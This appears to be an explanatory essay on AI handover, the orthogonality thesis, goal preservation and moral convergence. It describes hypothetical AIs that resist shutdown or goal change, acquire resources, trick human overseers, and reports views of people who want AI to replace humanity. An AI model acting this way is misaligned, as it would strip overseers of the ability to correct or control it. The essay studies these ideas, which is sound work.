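# Would a superintelligent AI's goals be too alien for a human-centred handover of the future?

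## What is a human-centred handover, and why might it be wishful thinking?

People who work on AI use "handover", or sometimes "handoff", to mean the passing of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI. After a human-centred handover, values recognisably continuous with human ones would still shape the future. Machines would run governments, companies and perhaps the settlement of space, but people alive today, given time to understand the result, could see it as a continuation of what they cared about. Some people consider this one of the best outcomes available. Others call it wishful thinking because they do not expect a machine far cleverer than any human to want such a future.

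In the autumn of 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to quarrel publicly over this question. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everybody dying.

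### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields of thought. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a slightly stronger definition that covers all capacities, including economic and military ones. Neither definition covers what the AI cares about, which is the subject of most of the dispute over handover.

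An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. A commuter wants a train ticket to get to work, and may want the work only for the wage, but eventually the chain ends in things she wants for themselves. An AI has a goal, or "wants" something, in the sense used here if it chooses actions over a wide range of circumstances according to how well they bring about some outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

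The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a superintelligence's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears nobody any malice, but it needs metal and energy, so it acquires them. It would make fewer paperclips if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it guards against both. It would make more if it were more intelligent, so it improves itself. Almost any other ambitious goal would lead to much the same behaviour.

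This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its usual form. The machine in the example wants intelligence and resources only as means, and would give them up for enough paperclips. It also seeks to preserve its own final goal, as a means of achieving it.

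### What would change hands

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of handover. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought. It compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to people they expect to decide on their behalf.

A handover could happen gradually. AIs might take over one important decision after another because they decide better than humans, much as each generation slowly takes over from the last. States might also grant political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they make nearly all decisions through ordinary liberal procedures. Or rival factions might agree to let AIs decide, because each is sure it is right and expects the AIs to rule in its favour. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even the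 gradual routes would include some discrete choices, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system.

Giving an AI a task is different from handing it governance, at least at the extremes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, drew this line in November 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to give an AI more freedom to drive a car or design a cancer drug. The line is hard to draw between these extremes, since allocating a hospital's beds is a task but allocating a country's health budget is close to governing.

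### Three hopes

People who want the arrival of superintelligence to go well hope for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One hope is that humans will keep making the decisions, with AI to help them, which strictly means that no handover takes place. This is OpenAI's official position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should maximise human empowerment, and they give this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft calls systems that serve people "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has written that nobody should be content with a handover of society.

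Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued against the opposite view at greatest length. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gives his personal views, not the company's. The "silent consensus" is the industry's assumption that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told the audience that people share this assumption because they think this outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He also conceded that he might be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors.

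The second hope is for a handover to human values, in which AI makes the decisions but bases them on what humans value or a considered improvement on it. This is the human-centred handover proper. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes a cautious version from a bold one. In the cautious version, the AIs roughly mirror present human values, with the inconsistencies tidied up. In the bold version, they do moral philosophy carefully and act on the results, even where those differ greatly from current practice. Bentham's Bulldog favours the bold version and fears that the cautious one would lock in the moral errors of the twenty-first century. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described something in between called "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

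Scott Alexander, an influential blogger in Silicon Valley, seems to share this hope, at least as Teslo reads him. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned (meaning it had the intended goals), he would let it choose the direction for itself and humanity.

How many others agree is disputed. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites people familiar with internal discussions who say some Anthropic employees have come to agree that people will cede authority to superintelligent AI without disaster, and often think it right to do so. A company spokesperson answered that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei rejected the report's suggestion the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply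 consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Mowshowitz argues that the lab leaders who disown handover have no other plan for a world with superintelligence, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build it.

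The third hope is for succession, in which AI decides by its own values and people welcome it as an heir. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, has gathered a circle around the idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, opens at his invitation-only symposium in New York, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should be a mere tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

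According to the summary of *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, the cosmologist and former Royal Society president Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. On this view, the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future, and the loss of our species would matter less. The episode's title adds the condition that the machines be conscious, which many successionists leave out.

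The idea is older than the circle. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of AIs as the children of our minds, and that Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has called succession inevitable and said that people should not resist it. Teslo adds Elon Musk, who first took up AI partly to oppose such views. He now calls humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do, and holds that humanity would have succeeded if superintelligence went on to reach the stars.

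Many people hold views between these positions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, also came on the podcast. In the summary of The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, his successor is a whole civilisation that AI tools have helped to grow wiser. That view belongs with human control, though its aim of finding out what is truly good is close to the bold version of a handover to human values. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes another intermediate group: people who reject AI heirs but hope that humans will merge with machines or upload their minds, so that transformed versions of ourselves inherit the future. Torres thinks this path also leads towards the end of the human species.

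### Three senses of "alien"

Sceptics of handover often say that a superintelligence would be alien. The word covers three separate claims.

An AI may have alien concepts. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world and state its goals, and a machine's ontology might divide the world into categories that no human language has words for. An AI may also have alien wants, meaning final goals that no human has or can sympathise with. Or it may produce alien results, meaning a world that people would find strange or appalling after a very powerful AI had pursued its wants to the end.

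An AI's concepts can be alien without its goals being alien, and vice versa. A machine could think about medicine in categories that no doctor could follow and still share the doctor's goal of making the patient well. Another machine could have the goal of bringing about as many games of chess as possible, which any child can understand but nobody shares. If its goal were limited to a million games a day, it might leave the world much as it found it.

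Familiar wants can also lead to strange outcomes. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good for conscious beings to be happy. Bentham's Bulldog applies that idea at the scale of space and suggests that a good future might use the available resources to create as many happy digital minds as possible. Many readers would find that future alien, even though it involves no odd concepts or wants. So even if AIs think in human concepts, they may not want human things, and even if they do, people may not like the result.

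### The charge of wishful thinking

Two arguments support the charge that a human-centred handover is wishful thinking. People often conflate them, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens to a mind's goals over time.

Argument 1, from arbitrary goals:

1. An agent of any intelligence can have almost any final goal. (This is one form of what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.)
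2. Training does not reliably pick human goals, or near neighbours of them, out of that range.
3. A superintelligence keeps the final goal it has, since a change of goal would defeat the goal.
4. So a superintelligence that steers the future will probably steer it by some arbitrary goal, and human values will drop out.

MIRI's researchers are the best-known defenders of this argument, and one of Bensinger and colleagues' key points is that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The third premise often goes unstated, but without it we could infer little from the goals that training instils about the goals that govern the world a thousand years later.

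Argument 2, from drift towards capability:

1. Final goals change. Competing AIs copy, modify and displace one another, and a single AI can revise its goals when it reflects on them.
2. Competition and reflection both favour capability-serving goals, meaning final goals whose pursuit itself makes the agent more able, such as wanting greater intelligence.
3. Most of what humans value does not serve capability, and it uses up resources that could.
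4. So human goals fade, however well the first superintelligences started out.

The philosopher Nick Land is most associated with this second argument. In it, an agent comes to want intelligence and resources for their own sake, whereas in the paperclip example they are means to another goal, as they are for almost any agent. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, sees a human precedent in the AI industry, where organisations that began with all sorts of purposes converge on bringing AI about faster and devoting more of themselves to it.

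Either argument, if sound, would defeat the hope of a handover to human values, but they cannot both be fully right. The argument from arbitrary goals assumes that goals stay fixed, so that the accident of training matters for ever. But in that case a human goal that somebody did manage to instil would last as well as any other. The argument from drift assumes that goals move towards capability, so that the accident of training soon stops mattering and the far future is fairly predictable, not arbitrary. A critic may still hold each argument for a different kind of world, since goals might stay fixed under a singleton (a single decision-making power with no serious rivals) and drift where many AIs compete. But the critic then has to say which world is coming, and cannot treat the two arguments as strengthening each other.

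The charge could also fail altogether, in two ways. The first is moral convergence, in which sufficiently intelligent agents come to accept, and act on, the same moral conclusions. Long reflection would then lead an agent away from an arbitrary starting goal and towards morality, whereas in the argument from drift it leads towards capability. This would rescue a human-centred handover only if humans could recognise the morality the agents reached. The second is inheritance. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and might take on human values along with human language. That would make the second premise of the argument from arbitrary goals false, but the inherited values would still have to last.

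An optimist who appeals to both has to reconcile goals that change with goals that stay fixed. Bentham's Bulldog's proposal amounts to one way of doing this, which is to build AIs with good character from the start, including a readiness to change their values when they meet a better argument.

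## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and how much does it prove?

The argument from arbitrary goals begins with the premise that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named this premise the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". He adds that this holds only "in principle", and for more or less any level of intelligence and more or less any goal.

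Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out good judgement about what to want. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks he is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what gives an agent power over the world.

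Bostrom allowed for some "weak constraints". A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) restates the thesis without the phrase "freely vary" and no longer calls the constraints weak, though its arguments differ little from the paper's, according to the review *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) welcomes the new wording but argues that the constraints still defeat the basic point, because vast numbers of goals cannot be combined with, or cannot survive alongside, vast numbers of levels of intelligence. The constraints Bostrom names do rule out some combinations, but only where the agent is too simple for its goal or the goal concerns the agent's own intelligence, and neither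 is true of the paperclip maximiser.

### The weak and strong forms

*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article edited by Yudkowsky, separates two claims. Weak orthogonality is the claim that there is a possible agent that pursues a given goal. Strong orthogonality adds that this agent needs no special twist, inefficiency or blind spot, so pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself requires. Bostrom's version is close to the weak form, and he notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

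Some goals are impossible for any agent to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form of the thesis allows for such cases, because the difficulty comes from the goal itself.

As a rough equation, the strong form is:

length of the agent's program = length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

The "length of its intelligence" is the length of the code for learning, predicting and planning, and the constant is the length of the code that connects this machinery to a goal. To turn a paperclip maximiser into a diamond maximiser, a programmer would rewrite only the goal. Someone who denies the strong form thinks the equation lacks a term that depends on intelligence and goal together. For example, a brilliant agent might need elaborate extra code to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and a more brilliant agent would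 need more of it. The weak form would still hold even if that term were enormous. The equation is only rough because it counts code length, while the strong form also covers the computation needed to run the agent. Objections based on limited computing power concern that computation, since a short program can be hopelessly slow.

### The arguments for it

David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact there is without coming to want anything in particular. That would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good and be motivated by them. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom tries to show that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if beliefs can motivate. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it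 to do. It might be extremely intelligent and never form the motivating beliefs. Or its mind might work so differently from ours that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire. For similar reasons, he thinks the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts.

Yudkowsky's argument relies even less on Hume. How many paperclips an action would produce is a factual question, and so is which action would produce the most. An agent can make paperclips by answering only such questions. It doesn't need a mistaken view of right and wrong, because it doesn't use any view of right and wrong to choose its actions.

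Another argument is based on the number of possible minds. Bostrom points out that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem to be very different people, would look nearly identical on a table. All humans form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, so our sense of what any mind would naturally want comes from a small, unrepresentative sample. Yudkowsky adds that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 such minds, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

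This argument is weak on its own, and Yudkowsky concedes that it would equally support the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of the article, compared it to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Even a very large space may have a structure that rules out some combinations. The argument is useful mainly against the habit of imagining an AI as a strange kind of person.

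The "offer to pay" argument is stronger. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it made. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. They would do the necessary research, keep themselves fed, and put off making paperclips while they built better factories. If people could do this planning for money, an agent could do the same planning unpaid because it wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to produce cubes for a large enough fee, there is another possible mind whose actions are directly driven by those same calculations.

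A lack of curiosity would not necessarily make the unpaid agent a worse scientist. If a person can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, the agent could see it too, and it would then study electromagnetism to get them.

Armstrong (2013) gives a harsher version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A person with a gun to his head will pursue almost any goal the gunman names, without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build an AI that works the same way, with a simple module that checks progress towards a goal and threatens to erase the rest of the system if it makes too little progress. The AI as a whole would then pursue the module's goal with the intelligence of the rest of the system.

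These cases show that planning for an odd goal need not be harder than planning for a sensible one. They do not show that a mind with only the odd goal would be as easy to train, or that it would keep the goal. The human who makes paperclips for money has a separate reason to keep making them, but for the argument to work, the agent must keep making them without such a reason.

The swap argument tries to show directly that the goal is a replaceable part. In the standard model of rational choice, an agent considers each available action a, estimates the probability P of each outcome o that might follow, and has a utility function U that scores how good each outcome is. It then picks the action with the highest value of

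Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose an agent can open either a wire factory, with a 90% chance of producing a million paperclips, or a clinic, with an 80% chance of curing a thousand patients. If U counts paperclips, the factory scores 900,000 and the clinic nothing. If U counts cured patients, the clinic scores 800 and the factory nothing. The agent's choice flips, but its knowledge of factories and clinics, which is all in P, stays exactly the same. Whoever can write such an agent with one U can write it with another.

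Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for an AI built this way. There are exact mathematical descriptions of such agents. The best known is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer supplies, though no real computer could run it. But Armstrong points out that many minds, including neural networks and humans, have no separate slot for U. Yudkowsky notes that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, so nobody could easily make it want diamonds to exist in the world. The thesis requires only that some design can hold a given goal, and particular designs may allow far fewer goals.

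### Why an agent would guard its goal

The orthogonality thesis concerns a mind at a single moment. The argument from arbitrary goals also assumes that a superintelligence would keep its goal, perhaps for thousands of years. Bostrom expects this because an agent is more likely to get what it wants now if it still wants it later. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the logic with a paperclip maximiser that is considering a switch to thumbtacks. The maximiser has not switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard switching is a bad idea.

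Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who does not want people to die. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill, he would refuse it because he could foresee that people would die if he took it. He would judge the pill by his current values rather than the values it would give him.

This argument assumes that the agent has a definite final goal, chooses by the consequences it expects, foresees how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour, and can prevent changes it does not want. Humans meet these conditions poorly. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we do not know exactly what they are. He also mentions people who decide to have a child knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time.

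Preventing unwanted goal change could also be a hard technical problem. An agent that rewrites its own code or builds a successor has to make sure the new version keeps the old goal. Yudkowsky accepts that if this were especially difficult for goals like making paperclips, it would count against the thesis. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that keep any chosen goal through self-modification. These designs are a proof of principle, but the computing time they need rises too steeply for anyone to run them.

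Bostrom himself lists four situations in which even an ideal agent might change its final goal:

- It wants others to see that it has trustworthy goals, so that they will make deals with it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- One of its goals is about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up more storage than it is worth, because the situations it covers will almost never arise.

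The first two arise only when other agents matter. An AI with no serious rivals would have less reason to change.

### What a denier must accept

Armstrong thinks that the thesis, taken literally, is false. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will not get much done. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. Then he asks what somebody who still denies the thesis has to believe. For at least one remaining goal G, slightly condensed, they must believe that:

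1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.
4. Neither that society nor any alien one could itself achieve G, however much it wanted to.
5. No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
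6. No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

The later items all follow from the first and are there to show how much someone who denies the thesis must accept. Armstrong finds the fourth especially hard to reconcile with human nature, since societies have organised themselves around many strange aims.

He then considers superintelligences that humans could build, directly or with the help of other AIs. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis for these systems must also hold that nobody can build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If somebody could, they could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and pick the best one for G, and the pair together would be a superintelligence with goal G. The denier must also hold that a superintelligence would always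 trick a committee of overseers trying to keep it working towards G.

A third trick uses a benevolent AI that would do almost anything for one day in return for a large enough reward. Its owner could run it for the day, switch it off before giving the reward, and start again with a fresh copy. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe that this and every other trick anyone might think of would fail.

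Some items on the longer list are less far-fetched than others. Many people who worry about AI would readily believe that a superintelligence could trick any human committee, and Armstrong admits that his argument from oversight fails if the AI is "fantastically superhuman". The oracle argument does not depend on overseers in the same way, and seems stronger.

A more basic problem with the list is that it refutes only a very strong kind of convergence. Armstrong defines convergence as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of present human motivations. Hardly anyone needs to claim that much. He also describes a weaker claim, "incompleteness", that no superintelligence we design could have certain large categories of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to contradict the orthogonality thesis, and he concedes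 that his argument works less well against it.

A still weaker claim is that superintelligences only tend to be kind. Someone could agree that oracles are possible, that overseers sometimes succeed and that a determined society could build a paperclip maximiser, and still expect nineteen superintelligences out of twenty to turn out kind. Nothing in Armstrong's list counts against this view, because every item on it concerns what can or cannot exist. Armstrong acknowledges that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, and writes that for designers it is mainly a warning to work carefully on the goals they put in.

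### An agent that rewrites its own goal

Miller and colleagues challenge the thesis differently, by considering how other agents would affect an AI's goals. They use "strong" in their own sense, for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in every environment. Their weak version requires only that each pair is compatible in some environment. They accept the weak version and offer counterexamples to the strong one.

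Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Her cooperation is worth more to the AI than the reward, but once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so it will not. Alice foresees this and does not cooperate, which leaves them both worse off. The AI could avoid this by visibly rewriting its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its promises. Alice would then trust it and cooperate, and the AI would do better even by its original goal.

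It makes sense for an AI to change its utility function only if it expects to gain by its old standard, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of the function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else does not care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues say that the full thesis applies to it. An AI with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. The most extreme case is what they call a hyper-competitive environment, in which many AIs with the same technology compete for resources, do not coordinate, and die if they fall even slightly behind.

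In their model of that environment, each AI meets a random partner every day and plays a game in which both gain if they can trust each other. Each AI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others, for example by being a reliable ally, and the remaining 1 − p to everything else it wants. The higher its p, the more resources it gets. If the others are at 0.90, an AI at 0.91 does slightly better and one at 0.89 starves. So p rises towards one, and the AIs keep almost nothing of their original goals.

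An AI could agree to every change to its goal and still end up with a result that is terrible by its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by both adopting a half-and-half goal. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their half-and-half standard, peace and a vast number of thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues think a prudent agent would guard against this by committing from the start to refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. They therefore expect the weight on paperclips to shrink in a competitive world but probably never to reach zero.

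They call this a violation of the orthogonality thesis because a more intelligent AI would understand game theory better and so end up with a different goal. They acknowledge that one could instead describe most of their cases as exceptions to goal preservation. That seems the better description, because Armstrong's version of the thesis is about which agents can exist, and he explicitly sets aside how they change. A paperclip maximiser surrounded by other agents can exist and be as intelligent as any of them, even if only for a while.

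This weakens a different premise of the argument from arbitrary goals, that a superintelligence keeps the goal it has, and whether it does so depends on the model's assumptions. If the AIs could agree on a maximum for p and enforce it, they could keep much of what they originally wanted.

### Possible and likely

Critics most often accept that the thesis is true but object to how people use it. Showing that a superintelligence could have goals that are terrible for humans does not show that there is a serious chance it will. Some people go further and treat its goal as a random draw from all possible goals, nearly all of which would be bad for us, and conclude that disaster is almost certain. The arguments of Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky for the thesis support only the claim about possibility, but in debate it is easy to defend that claim and then carry on as if one had defended the stronger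 ones. The name adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

The goals of actual AIs will depend on who builds them, how, and for what purpose. Knowing that almost any goal is possible tells us little about which ones they will have, just as knowing that a typewriter can produce any sequence of letters tells us little about what people type. Bostrom gives ways to predict a superintelligence's goals despite the thesis. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they intended, and if they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. He also asserts that it would be easier to build an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. He made this claim about likelihood years before AI systems learned to talk from human writing, and the thesis doesn't support it, because the thesis is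 only about which goals are possible.

A reader on Arbital made a sharper version of the complaint, calling the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it. The thesis is empty if "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, and it may well be false if "any goal" means any goal we have not yet ruled out, because we may discover further restrictions. The reader's example was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Yudkowsky replied that we could exclude such agents and lose nothing that matters, since both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would still be possible.

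In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace (2026) distinguishes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such goals are a plausible result of real training, self-modification and competition. He concedes the logical claim and attacks the empirical one. The argument from arbitrary goals does need something like the empirical claim, but anyone who relies on that claim has to argue for it separately, and refuting it would not refute Bostrom's thesis.

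Defenders of the thesis reply that they meant it to answer people who think a superintelligence would be too clever to want anything stupid, not to show that bad goals are likely. The book's website illustrates this with a dialogue between two alien birds, whose species feels deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. The boy-bird is sure that other intelligent species would eventually see what they were missing, since putting the correct number of stones in its nests would take a spacefaring civilisation almost no effort. The girl-bird answers that the amount of effort is irrelevant because these aliens would not care about correct nests even slightly, and that if they went looking for new goals, they would choose ones that suited the goals they already had.

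She does not think thirteen stones are any less correct because of this, and she allows that love and friendship might arise in many evolved species. She claims only that intelligence would not by itself lead anyone to care about nests. When the boy-bird asks about a machine that the aliens might build by accident, she is less hopeful, but her reason concerns how minds come about, since building a machine is so unlike evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two matters in the same way. They write that the thesis does not imply anything about how easy it is to give an AI any particular goal, and that they have a separate argument for expecting modern training to produce strange and unintended goals.

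Yudkowsky uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned in the comments on Arbital against near-certainty about even this much. He thought that if some goals turned out to be incompatible with great intelligence, human values were much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

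The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe. But it does not establish how likely any goal is, human or alien, so the premise that training will fail to give an AI human goals needs separate evidence.

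## Would a superintelligence reason its way to a morality humans recognise?

Someone can accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist and still expect actual superintelligences to work out what is right and do it. If they did, a handover could go well even if training had given them poor goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them, and that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will accept them whether or not its designers want it to.

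For this to produce a human-centred handover, four claims have to be true:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone happens to think or want.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them, even against the goals it had before.
4. They lie close enough to what humans value for people to recognise the result as a continuation of their own concerns.

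Most of the published argument is about whether an AI would discover moral truths and care about them. Less of it is about how closely those truths match human values. If they differ enough, AIs could become perfectly moral and still build a future that people would hate.

### Are there moral truths to find?

Moral realists think a superintelligence would reason its way to a morality humans recognise. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% accept or lean towards anti-realism.

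But not every theory of moral facts would help here. Of the roughly one thousand philosophers who answered a more detailed question, 27% leaned towards moral facts that lie outside the natural world, 32% towards moral facts that are part of it, and 21% towards constructivism, which holds that moral facts are whatever a suitable process of reflection or agreement would arrive at. Some versions start from the attitudes of the people reflecting. An AI could learn moral facts of that kind as an anthropologist learns a village's customs, without having any reason to adopt them.

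The best-known scientific challenge to realism comes from evolution. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Joyce and Sharon Street argue that natural selection shaped our values much as the pill shaped your belief, since knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors have more children. Philosophers disagree strongly about whether this argument works. If it does, it threatens our knowledge of moral truths more directly than their existence, and a realist who accepts it must expect the truth, if there is one, to look quite unlike what humans believe.

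Agents might converge even without moral truths, for example by each thinking carefully about what it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that even humans probably wouldn't, because ethics has many "free parameters", meaning questions that careful reflection can settle in more than one way. Two people could both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If no fact settles the matter, they have no reason to reach the same answer.

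Another possibility is that clever agents would learn to treat one another well out of self-interest. The blogger nostalgebraist cannot imagine a world of brilliant maximisers that fail to notice how much they all lose by constantly undercutting one another. *Response to nostalgebraist* answers that "cooperation does not require kindness". An agent can keep its bargains with anyone able to help or harm it and have no concern for anyone else, and humans may have little ability to help or harm a superintelligence.

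### Would a superintelligence find them?

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans already know things they cannot check, such as that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the visible universe. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but the general ability to reason that it gave them also works on philosophy. A moral realist can add that any superintelligence would know a great deal of mathematics, even though nobody observes numbers.

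The comparison with mathematics is less encouraging than it looks, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step and moral philosophers have nothing similar. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make an agent more coherent. In that case, an agent with the wrong starting points could end up with consistent but false beliefs, such as that only paperclips matter, however long it reflected.

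An AI that cannot feel anything might be unable to see why pleasure is good and pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs learn from human writing and will probably pick up many human intuitions. Current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. If learning from human writing is not enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

Human intuitions would give an AI a sensible place to start, but they would also make its conclusions weaker evidence of moral truth. If humans and AIs agree about ethics because the AIs learned it from humans, their agreement does not show that either is right. If evolution distorted our values, an AI that learned from us would in effect inherit the distortion.

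Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on advanced AI, has proposed a way round this. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this may be the most promising plan, but notes that it could fail if getting ethics right depends on having the right intuitions rather than on reasoning well.

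### Can knowledge change what an agent wants?

The two classic answers come from David Hume and Immanuel Kant, and Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* applies both to AI. Humeans think that no desire is irrational in itself. You should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but when the world doesn't fit your desires, you can try to change it. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

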